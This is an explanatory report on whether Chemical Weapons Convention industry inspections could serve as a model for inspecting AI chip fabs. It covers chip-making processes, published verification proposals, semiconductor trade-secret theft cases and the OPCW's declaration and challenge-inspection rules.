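# Chemical Weapons Convention industry inspections as a model for inspecting chip fabs

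## Chemical plant inspections, chip fabs and the proposals that link them

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty banning chemical weapons, came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. All of them have agreed to let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague into their civilian chemical plants. Most of the plants inspected belong to companies that are not suspected of violations and have trade secrets to protect, so much of the treaty's detailed text covers how to inspect a plant without revealing those secrets.

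Since 2023, a few AI policy researchers have suggested sending inspectors into fabs, the factories that make computer chips. Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips that very few plants can make. A state that could count these chips where they are made would know a good deal about the AI systems its rivals could build. No such inspection regime exists for fabs.

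### Why a weapons treaty reaches ordinary factories

The CWC bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and it required those with stockpiles to destroy them. The United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023. Destroying stockpiles is not enough, because many of the chemicals used in weapons are also used to make everyday goods. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and today it is a raw material for polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. Thiodiglycol is a solvent in some inks and dyes, and a single reaction turns it into mustard gas.

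The drafters therefore defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical, or a precursor that could be used to make one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that use. Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the treaty also sorts chemicals into three "schedules" by danger and civilian use, with a further category for plants that make none of the listed chemicals.

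| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapon agents and their closest precursors, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with a weapons history or potential that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |
| Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) | Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals above a set tonnage | Makers of solvents or pesticide ingredients |

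The treaty covers other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) because of their equipment. A plant with the reactors, piping and safety gear to make pesticides could in some cases switch to making weapon agents or their precursors.

Every member state has a National Authority, a government office that collects reports from companies and sends the OPCW a declaration of the country's plants and their activities. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared plant to check that declaration, and the visit implies no accusation. At a Schedule 2 plant, they check that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals, that production matches the declared figures and that none of the product has gone to a banned use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence as a tour, an inspection plan, a physical inspection and a review of records,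 with more time and effort for the riskier schedules. Plant managers can ask for managed access, which means negotiating limits on what the inspectors see and offering other evidence in place of whatever stays hidden. In a challenge inspection, one member state accuses another and names a site, declared or not, and OPCW inspectors go there at short notice.

### From blank wafer to AI chip

A leading-edge fab builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the resist from a photomask, the plate that carries one layer of the chip's design. For the finest layers, the fab uses an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Etching cuts the pattern into the film. Other machines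 add impurities to the silicon, fill trenches with metal and polish the surface flat, and the cycle repeats. An advanced chip takes dozens of layers and more than a thousand steps over roughly three months. The settings for each step (gases, temperatures, times, doses) are its process recipe. After the last layer, probes test every die, the rectangle that will become one chip, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. A packaging plant, often on another site, mounts the working dies and tests them again.

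Chip makers usually state a fab's volume in monthly wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. This is a poor guide to how many AI chips a fab makes, because the number of chips per wafer depends on their size. A wafer has room for around sixty of the processor dies in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, which measure about 814 square millimetres each. The same wafer could hold more than six hundred phone processors of 100 square millimetres. Some dies don't work, and chip makers rarely publish the yield, the share that do.

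AI processors also need memory, which is made in different factories. A logic chip such as a processor contains many kinds of circuit, while a memory chip repeats one tiny cell billions of times. Memory plants use the same types of machines as logic plants but tune them to build deep, narrow capacitors cheaply, and they depend less on EUV light. AI accelerators place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. To make HBM, manufacturers form vertical copper connections through memory dies, grind the dies thin and stack eight, twelve or more of them on a base chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Wafers for HBM go through much of the same process as wafers for ordinary memory, so an inspector would learn more about HBM output from the lines that make the vertical connections and stack the dies than from the number of wafers a memory plant starts.

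### What inspectors would check in a fab

The proposals come from a small circle of people with different agreements in mind. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used nuclear inspections as the model and sketched how states could track every cutting-edge AI chip. Wasil and colleagues considered limits on the size of training runs and data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check on each other. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. The most ambitious text, also from MIRI, is a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*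 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and monitor every sizeable group of AI chips.

All the proposals start from the difficulty of finding missing chips, which look like any other computer part from a distance. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than twenty facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, and watching those is far easier than searching the world's data centres afterwards. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their paper repeats the advice to follow chips rather than data centres.

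Under these proposals, inspectors inside a fab would check how much it could make, how many AI chips it actually makes, and whether those chips have the features the parties have agreed on.

Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors count a fab's lithography machines and measure its floor area to work out an upper limit on output. If a site has EUV scanners, they argue, inspectors can tell fairly easily what class of chip it can make. Suppose a fab has 20 EUV scanners, each exposing 150 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, for a total of 1.8 million exposures a month. If every wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the fab can finish at most 90,000 wafers a month; if a wafer needs only 10, the limit is 180,000. The limit therefore depends on the number of exposures per wafer, which is part of the chip maker's process and can't be found by counting scanners. The method also misses plants that don't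 use EUV. Micron has made HBM with older lithography, and China's SMIC has produced AI processors for Huawei without EUV scanners, which export controls keep out of the country.

Baker would go further and have each state declare its chip-making machines. Inspectors would then search declared fabs for machines missing from the list, compare the buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms, and check purchasing records for equipment or materials that the declared machines would not need. Scher and Thiergart likewise want inspectors to confirm that a plant has the capacity its owners claim.

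The number of AI chips is harder to verify, because a fab could report all its machines honestly and still understate what they produce. Baker proposes tracking production levels with instruments on the machines or their power supply. Monitors would also track purchases of manufacturing materials and permanently watch the fence and gates for undeclared shipments. Scher and Thiergart add cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. In the draft treaty, an international technical body would track new AI chips through production, sale, transfer and installation in a declared data centre. Tracking would start with the fabrication of logic chips and HBM and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. States would have to halt AI chip production at any plant where such tracking proved infeasible, and the treaty's governing council could cap the world's annual output to prevent any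 country from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for monitoring a fab's gates. Scher and colleagues point out that its inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving certain missile plants. But those inspectors only had to examine vehicles large enough to hold a missile. A wafer carrying sixty AI processors fits in a shallow box, and chemicals, spare parts and waste regularly pass through a fab's gates.

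Inspectors would also have to tell AI chips from other chips. In one passage of the draft treaty's commentary, Scher and colleagues call chip monitoring more complicated than missile monitoring, since a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. In another, they describe AI chips as easy to distinguish by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for matrix multiplication. Both can be true, depending on the stage of production. A packaged accelerator has memory stacks beside the logic die, and anyone with a little training can recognise it. A bare logic wafer has no HBM attached, so an inspector would need to look at the design, or at least at the size and layout of the dies, to tell AI dies from phone dies.

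Agreed features are circuits or markings that a treaty might require, such as a unique identifier, a way to report the chip's location, or a limit on its use. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors examine a sample of chips for these features, possibly partway through production. Inspectors could then see layers that later ones would cover, but they would also see how the maker builds the chip. Baker prefers to sample finished chips soon after production and considers checking the machines instead, to see that they build in the right features from the start. A footnote warns that this might be technically harder, disrupt the fab more and raise stronger worries about secrecy. Scher and Thiergart would start earlier, with a small group of experts from each country studying the design for hidden ways around the rules. The experts would then test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that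 the fab had followed the design.

### How feasible the proposers think it is

Scher and Thiergart give inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs their top feasibility rating, "high", with a lead time of under a year. They estimate that building secure location reporting into the chips would take at least two years. They call these estimates rough, and their paper assumes strong political will among the major powers, so the rating does not show whether a chip maker or its government would consent. They also assume that opponents might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks, which makes a lead time of under a year for a reliable system look optimistic.

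Baker tentatively judges that a system for accounting for chips from fabs through transport to data centres would be "highly reliable", because anyone trying to hold many AI chips in secret would have to get past at least five layers of checks, and because similar methods have a good record in nuclear arms control. Nobody has tested the fab part, and Baker presents the scheme as a demonstration that a system could be built largely from methods with successful precedents, "not a policy suggestion".

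Scher and colleagues write that monitoring existing chip production "seems quite feasible" because the industry is so concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three plants probably run the process behind most AI chips, and ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners. They acknowledge that China's domestic chip industry is an exception. Concentration makes it easier to know where to send inspectors, but it does not settle what they should do there. The draft treaty leaves both the monitoring methods and the definition of a chip production facility to an unwritten annex. The CWC's verification annex is much longer than the convention's articles.

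Wasil and colleagues do not rate fabs, but they think that inspections with enough access would make a verification system much more robust. They note that states may find inspections invasive and that a cheat could hide manufacturing capacity. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, focus instead on the computing inside data centres. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on that computing today, but that five years of serious work would probably make it possible, with special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly trusted facility for sensitive checks. If they are right, fab inspectors would have less to prove about each chip, though somebody would still have to know how many chips exist.

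These judgements are not fully independent. Aaron Scher is an author of both MIRI texts and the Oxford report. Peter Barnett worked on the draft treaty and the paper by Wasil's group, which credits Baker with some of its ideas.

Only Wasil and colleagues name the OPCW as a precedent for inspecting fabs in particular. Scher and colleagues borrow the idea of challenge inspections from the CWC and cite it as an example of a treaty that led governments to pass laws binding their own industries. Much of the rest of their proposal, like Baker's, comes from nuclear treaties, because the inspectors' task would be closer to nuclear accounting. OPCW inspectors at a commercial plant mainly look for things that should not be there. Under most of these schemes AI chips would still be lawful products, so inspectors would have to establish how many there were and where they went, as nuclear inspectors do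 with uranium. The chemical treaty offers long experience of inspecting ordinary commercial factories whose owners compete and guard their methods.

### Where things stand in October 2026

Researchers wrote all of these texts, and no government has adopted any of them. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. The nearest official step came on 25 September 2026, when the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November. The announced plans do not include inspections of chip plants.

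Any later agreement on chip production would have to include Taiwan, whose status China disputes and whose fabs make most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a member of the CWC, but it admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that its fabs could be inspected under a similar arrangement.

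## What chip makers keep secret, and which outsiders already enter their plants

An inspector sent to count AI chips would enter a plant whose owner keeps almost everything about how it runs secret. The finished chip is harder to hide because anyone can buy one and cut it open, and specialist firms such as TechInsights in Canada sell measurements and photographs of what is inside. Chip makers therefore concentrate on protecting their methods for building the chip reliably and in volume, along with related commercial information.

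### The secrets of a logic or memory plant

| Secret | Who would gain from it | How an outsider could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipes | Rival chip makers; tool makers competing for orders | From files and machine screens. Measuring a finished chip shows the result but not the settings |
| Order of the steps | Rival chip makers | From files; partly by following wafers from machine to machine for months |
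| Machine models, numbers and layout | Rivals planning a plant; tool makers | By looking; exact dimensions only from drawings |
| Specifications for cleanroom air and pure water | Rivals planning a plant; engineering contractors | From engineering files, or with instruments |
| Defect data | Rivals facing the same faults | From files and the screens of inspection machines |
| Yield | Rivals, investors, customers bargaining over price | From test records, or by calculation from wafers in and chips out |
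| Customers' designs | The customers' competitors | From design files and photomasks, or from a die under a microscope |
| Volumes by customer | Investors; the customers' competitors | From order and shipping records; perhaps from labels on wafer carriers |

A single recipe is worth little without the others. The settings for an etching step depend on the exact thickness and composition of a film laid down in an earlier step, so copying the etching step alone probably wouldn't work. The whole sequence is worth far more, because it also determines which machines to buy. Defect data save a rival time by showing which settings failed and why.

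A foundry makes logic chips to other companies' designs, so it also holds the secrets of customers that compete with one another, such as Nvidia and AMD. Each customer normally sees the yield on only its own wafers. Makers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, mostly sell chips of their own design, so they have fewer customer designs to protect. They guard the recipes for etching and cleaning tall, narrow capacitors and, in HBM plants, the methods for stacking dies.

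If each of the twelve dies in an HBM stack joins without a fault 99 percent of the time, about 89 percent of the stacks will work. At 97 percent per die, only about 69 percent will. A buyer who knew these yields could estimate the seller's costs. Only a handful of companies buy HBM in quantity, so the number of stacks shipped to one of them is a fair guide to how many AI accelerators it plans to build.

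### How the secrets have leaked

In the best-known Taiwanese case, the thieves took pictures of files rather than anything from the cleanroom. Chen Li-ming had worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC's Fab 12 before he joined the marketing division of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with etching machines and other tools, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, used the court's summary to report that in August 2023 a former colleague met him in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, opened a confidential file on a work laptop and let him photograph the screen. Another engineer did the same at home in 2025. Prosecutors said Chen wanted to adapt Tokyo Electron's etching machines to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which went into mass production in late 2025. A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an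 unsuspecting colleague's password and sent him pictures of files on the next generation, the 14-angstrom process.

Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison on 27 April 2026 and Chen Wei-chieh to six. The two engineers who had opened their laptops received three years and two years. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but may suspend the fine if the company pays the same sum in compensation to TSMC and the treasury. The judge found that Chen Li-ming's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance", as Chan (2026) reported in *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any organisational involvement, and its subsidiary did not appeal. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals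 of both Chens.

That month Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. The case grew out of an investigation into a suspected espionage network with links to the Chinese military, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026).

The South Korean cases involve larger thefts. The most serious case concerns ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, and Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. Samsung's "process recipe plan" lists the machines, the order in which wafers pass through them and the conditions at each step. Investigators say that in September 2016 an engineer surnamed Park copied the details by hand onto 12 pages of notes and carried them out of the company. According to Financial News' *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future*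 (2025), he used pen and paper for fear that security systems would detect a phone or a computer.

CXMT's own 615-step plan came together quickly after Park arrived and then barely changed. In 2018 the company committed 1.5 trillion won to a "one-pass" investment, ordering all the machines for its target output at once. A former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who handled equipment spending at CXMT, testified that no company would take that risk unless it was sure the plan would work (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT*). Jeon had already confessed and was hoping for a shorter sentence. Most of the other defendants say they didn't know of any stolen plan and argue that former Samsung engineers rebuilt the process from their combined experience and memories.

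An appeal court cut Jeon's sentence from seven years to five, partly because of that testimony. Kim, who headed CXMT's first development team, received six years and four months at a retrial in April 2026. Park is still at large, and the trials of several others continue. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* reports that, according to prosecutors, CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2 percent. Prosecutors also say the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024. The sales estimate is based on one year's fall in exports, and CXMT might have won some of those orders anyway.

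Two other South Korean cases are closer to an inspector's situation. In one, staff at an SK hynix supplier learned the chip maker's cleaning recipes and part of its transistor process legitimately, through their work with it, as an inspector would. They passed both to a Chinese competitor around 2018. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an 18-month sentence for the supplier's vice president and a fine of 1 billion won for the supplier, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prison Sentence Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company*.

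In the other case, prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive surnamed Choi in 2023 of trying to build a copy of a Samsung plant in China. He allegedly used its blueprints, its cleanroom engineering data and its "process layout", a drawing of the position and floor area of the eight main groups of production steps. Prosecutors valued this material at 300 billion won or more (Asia Business Daily, *Prosecutors Indict Former Executive for Replicating Samsung Electronics' Semiconductor Factory in China*). Choi's lawyer replied that nobody ever built the plant, that the drawings don't reveal how to make chips, and that experts could work out the layout from Google Maps (IBTimes UK, *Former Samsung executive accused of stealing chip secrets to help Foxconn*). Satellite pictures show buildings and pipework but not which machines stand where. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of chip engineering quoted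 by BusinessLIVE (2023), said that layout and cleanroom conditions are critical to high yields, but that some of Choi's data might not be sensitive.

### Secrecy laws and foreign inspectors

Taiwan and South Korea both treat their chip technology as a matter of national security. Since 2022 Taiwan's National Security Act has made it a special crime to take trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for a foreign country or organisation. The penalty is five to twelve years in prison. The protected technologies include manufacturing processes more advanced than 14 nanometres (ABC Color, *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel*, 2026) and the key gases, chemicals and equipment that go with them, so they cover nearly everything in a leading-edge fab.

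Tokyo Electron's nationality was crucial in the TSMC case, according to Domino Theory, even though Chen worked for its Taiwanese branch. An international inspectorate would also be a foreign organisation, and some of its staff might come from China. Inspectors would have permission from TSMC and the government, but it would cover only what the parties had agreed. The judge sentenced Chen to ten years even after accepting that he mainly wanted to do better at his job. An inspector who photographed the wrong screen could therefore be in legal danger, unless the agreement granted immunity like that of OPCW inspectors under the CWC.

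South Korea's main law is the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. The government designates "national core technologies", which companies may send abroad only through licences or partnerships that the law allows. The category also covers older technology, such as the 20-nanometre DRAM in the copy-plant case, which was several generations old. Sentences can reach 15 years, although Financial News complained in December 2025 that courts often gave less than five or suspended the term. Since a change in July 2025, prosecutors have to prove that a leaker knew the technology would be used abroad, but no longer that the leaker aimed for this.

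Recent rulings have widened the law further. In May 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of an acquittal over the technology for making ultrapure water, which fabs use to rinse wafers (Financial News, *Supreme Court Says Semiconductor 'Ultra-Pure Water Technology' Also Qualifies* (2026)). A plant's utilities can thus be protected along with its recipes. In February the same court ruled in Kim's case that leaking a trade secret and using it are separate crimes, and that accomplices who exchange secrets with one another are guilty of leaking them. Although the case involved theft, the ruling suggests that the law would also have to specify which colleagues an inspector may share notes with.

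The legal protection has gaps, even for HBM. An SK hynix employee who hoped to join a Huawei subsidiary took 77 photographs of a training file on hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies without solder. The courts convicted him of leaking image-sensor secrets but acquitted him over the bonding file, because the technology did not fully meet the trade ministry's definition of "advanced technology" (Asia Business Daily, *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*). A company that admitted inspectors could not count on criminal law to protect everything they saw. Any agreement would need new domestic laws in both places to permit the inspections and to punish inspectors who abused them.

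### The outsiders who already have passes

Chip makers nonetheless let outsiders into their cleanrooms every day. The largest group is engineers from tool makers such as ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, who install, calibrate and repair machines. Some work at a single customer's plant for years. When the United States restricted American support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, American suppliers had to withdraw staff stationed at Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of flash memory.

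Service engineers enter under the contracts that cover the machines. They sign confidentiality agreements, leave their phones and cameras outside, and carry badges that open only the areas where they work. They see more than most visitors because diagnosing a fault requires data from the machine, which may show how the customer runs it. The chip maker accepts this risk because it can't keep the machines running without them. It can also punish a supplier for a leak by giving the next order to someone else. Tool makers have a strong interest in keeping each customer's information separate, since they sell to rival chip makers who would stop sharing information with them if it spread.

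Customers' auditors come to check quality. A company that buys chips for cars or data centres wants evidence that the plant controls its processes and won't change a material without warning. The supply contract usually includes the right to audit. The two sides agree on a date and an agenda weeks ahead, and escorts take the auditors along a route that avoids other customers' work. The auditors do much of their work outside the cleanroom, reading procedures, calibration records and control charts, often on a screen in a meeting room. They seldom take copies of sensitive documents. Because they are checking whether the plant follows its own rules, they can look at a chart showing that a film's thickness stayed within limits without learning how the machine produced it.

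A stricter type of audit covers chips for bank cards and passports. Their makers seek certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. For higher-level certificates, evaluators from a licensed laboratory visit the sites that handle the product, including the design office, the mask shop, the fab and the test plant. They examine fences, badges, alarms and computer networks. They also check that the site can account for wafers and rejected dies until they are destroyed, because a criminal could study a stolen reject to learn how to attack cards in circulation.

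The chip maker requests this audit and pays for it. The evaluators are bound to secrecy, and a government agency, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews their findings. The agency publishes a short certification report and keeps the detailed results confidential. European schemes generally let a site reuse its results for about two years, and the German office has certified TSMC fabs this way. The audit comes closer than any other to what an AI treaty would need, because the evaluators test whether a plant can keep track of individual dies. But they assume that the plant's managers want the system to work. They look for thieves and careless staff, and might not catch managers who kept a second set of records. Card chips are also made on older production lines, whose processes are less sensitive than leading-edge ones.

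The remaining visitors work for a foreign government. The United States requires licences for exporting many chip-making machines to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can make an end-use check before or after a shipment. An American official visits the plant to confirm that the machine is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as stated. The official can confirm the location by checking the serial number, but confirming the use can be harder, for example when a licence allows a machine to make older memory chips but not advanced ones. China's Ministry of Commerce must agree to each check, and its officials normally attend.

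For years China delayed many of these visits. In October 2022 the Bureau adopted a policy under which it could put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the company's government blocked a check for 60 days, and on the much more damaging Entity List after another 60. It put Yangtze Memory on the first list that month and on the Entity List in December. The threat of losing supplies evidently helped, because that December the Bureau also took about two dozen Chinese companies off the unverified list after officials had completed checks on them.

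As "validated end users", Samsung and SK hynix could import approved American machines for their Chinese plants in Xi'an and Wuxi without a licence for each shipment. In return, validated end users describe the plant and its products, keep records, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. At the end of 2025, Washington withdrew this status from these plants and from TSMC's plant in Nanjing, and replaced it with yearly licences. These arrangements show that leading memory companies will admit officials of a foreign state if their supply of machines depends on it. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a visit that brought it no benefit. The officials were also tracking imported machines rather than counting chips.

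### What a walk through the cleanroom would reveal

A visitor to a modern fab would rarely see a bare wafer, let alone a design. Wafers travel in sealed plastic carriers on rails under the ceiling, and the machines open the carriers only inside their own enclosures. The settings are in the machines' software, and a visitor could learn the order of the steps only by following the same wafers through the whole plant. Yield and defect data are in the plant's computer system. A visitor who kept away from the screens would therefore leave without the kind of secrets in Park's notes or Chen's photographs.

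The machines are in plain view, and an experienced process engineer could count them, note their makers and models, and see how the plant groups them. An engineer who saw a high proportion of machines for depositing films one atomic layer at a time could guess at the structure of the transistors or capacitors. Rival chip makers would value this information, and tool makers would like to know which competitor supplies each step. But Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors count lithography machines, so managed access could limit the detail inspectors see but couldn't hide that count without defeating the purpose of the visit.

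Secrets on the plant floor are most exposed on screens and labels. A screen may show a recipe's name and a few of its settings, and a label may identify a customer's batch to someone who knows the code. Plants can cover or switch off most of these for an hour. Long stays are riskier because a resident inspector would have time to notice patterns and, as Park's 12 pages showed, an expert needs little on paper.

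The theft cases support this ranking, up to a point. The thieves went after documents, usually with an insider's help, and prosecutors in these cases never alleged that anyone had learned a process by looking around a cleanroom. But that kind of theft would be much harder to prove, because a visitor who remembers something leaves no photographs on a server or file records in a log.

To find out how many AI chips a plant had made, an inspector would have to read its order books, test results and shipping records, not just walk through it. Those records also show how much each customer buys and would let the inspector work out the yield. None of the outsiders who enter plants today reads all of them on behalf of a foreign government.

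## Declaring plants, and finding the ones left out

Routine inspections cover only plants that a government has declared, and the government depends on companies to report them. Each company decides whether it makes enough of a relevant chemical to have to report. If an owner or a government leaves a plant out, routine inspections won't cover it. Finding it takes a different procedure, which no member state is known to have used.

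### What a chemical plant has to report

For each category, the treaty's Verification Annex sets a yearly amount above which a government must declare a site, and usually a higher amount above which the OPCW may inspect it.

| Category | Declare above | Inspect above | How the site reports output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, starred (only BZ, an incapacitating agent) | 1 kg | 10 kg | Exact total |
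| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Exact total |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Exact total |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Five ranges, the lowest 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest above 100,000 |
| OCPF, all unlisted organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Three ranges, the lowest under 1,000 tonnes and the highest above 10,000 |
| OCPF, one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Four ranges, the lowest under 200 tonnes and the highest above 10,000 |

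The last row has a lower declaration threshold because nerve agents and mustard gas contain those elements, so a plant used to handling them would be easier to convert.

Schedule 2 sites have the most to report. The treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, covers sites that use a listed chemical as well as those that make it. The Schedule 3 rules cover only sites that make one. A Schedule 2 site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next year. It reports its production capacity, the exact amounts it made, used, imported and exported, and where the chemical went.

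Governments must declare each year's activity within 90 days after the year ends. For scheduled chemicals, they also send a forecast 60 days before the year begins and must report any extra activity at least five days before it starts.

Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives don't count as OCPFs. Weak mixtures are generally exempt from declaration too. NACWC, India's National Authority, gives the cut-off as a concentration of 1 percent for part A of Schedule 2 and 30 percent for part B. UK government guidance (2025) applies the declaration threshold to the combined output of a site's plants. In its example, three plants are expected to make 20, 25 and 15 kilograms of a part A chemical. The total of 60 kilograms is below the 100-kilogram threshold, so the site files nothing.

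### How tonnage ranges protect a firm

Take an imaginary plant that made 14,000 tonnes of phosgene last year for its owner's polycarbonate business and plans to make 22,000 tonnes next year. Under the rules in FAS's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, its declaration would contain:

- the name, owner and address of the site, and the building that houses the plant
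- the plant's main activities
- the chemical's name and registry number
- the purpose of production
- output of "10,000 to 100,000 tonnes" for both years

A tonne of polycarbonate takes about 0.4 tonnes of phosgene. If the form gave the exact tonnage, a rival who saw it could work out that the firm makes around 35,000 tonnes of plastic a year and is about to expand by more than half. The range would show only that the firm makes between 25,000 and 250,000 tonnes, and would hide the expansion.

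OCPFs declare even less. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, such a site reports its main activities, roughly how many relevant plants it has and a range for their output, but does not name its products. The annex also limits what the OPCW shares with other governments on request. The information they can get includes which sites exist and, for scheduled chemicals, which chemicals each site handles, but not the plants' tonnages.

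This protection is incomplete because each government also reports a national total for every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, as a quantity rather than a range. If a country has only one phosgene plant, the national total is that plant's output.

Ranges also make a declaration harder to check. The imaginary plant could make 50,000 tonnes more than it planned and its declaration would still be correct. For Schedule 3 this does little harm, because inspectors at those sites mainly look for signs that the plant has made weapon agents. At Schedule 2 sites they also check that none of the product has gone missing, so they need exact figures.

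### How accurate the declarations are

Some governments can't compel companies to report. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), 131 member states had comprehensive laws to carry out the treaty in November 2025, and 62 had partial laws or none. Three countries had joined the first group in the previous year. Many of the 62 have little chemical industry, so fewer plants probably go undeclared than the number suggests, but without a law nobody is required to look for them.

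The OPCW's yearly reports regularly mention governments that file late. Companies also struggle with the definitions. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) gives examples of common mistakes and advice on avoiding them. The 2022 revision, published 25 years after the treaty came into force, added a flowchart to help companies work out whether a product counts as the kind of organic chemical they must report.

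India's figures suggest that a country can miss many sites at first. NACWC's list shows 360 declared OCPFs in 2007 and 532 in 2010. Some of the added plants were probably new or had grown past the threshold, but an increase of almost half in three years suggests that officials were also finding plants that should have been declared earlier. The number then rose slowly, to 602 in 2023, when India declared 680 sites in all.

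Trade records provide a check that does not depend on one company's honesty. The exporting and importing countries both report shipments of scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. The figures often differ, mostly for harmless reasons. A cargo may leave in December and arrive in January, or one country may count a mixture that the other leaves out. The handbook has a separate annex on resolving these discrepancies. A discrepancy could in principle reveal an undeclared user, but so many are innocent that a suspicious one would be easy to overlook.

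On site, inspectors mostly find clerical errors, such as a wrong product code or a tonnage in the wrong range. Occasionally they arrive at a plant that should not have been on the inspection list because it makes too little or something else. These mistakes waste some of the couple of hundred industry inspections the OPCW carries out each year. They reveal little about undeclared plants, because inspectors find them only at declared sites.

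The OPCW can ask a government about a gap in its declarations, but it can't investigate on its own initiative. The Director-General told member states in 2025 that his staff had no authority to take up a matter themselves. If a government denies that a plant exists, another member state has to act.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Under the treaty, a state that suspects another of having an undeclared plant can request a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The accusing state names the country, describes the site, says which rule it thinks the country has broken and supplies its evidence. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

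The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable below, with hours counted from the inspection team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| By hour 12 | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
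| By hour 24 | The two sides agree on the perimeter of the site, or the state proposes its own |
| By hour 36 | The state brings the team to the perimeter, where inspectors watch the exits and can take air and soil samples |
| By hour 108 | The state lets the team inside, whether or not they have agreed on the perimeter |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The team inspects |

At a plant already declared under one of the three schedules, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and be let in after a briefing of no more than three hours. The shorter travel deadline does not apply to other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

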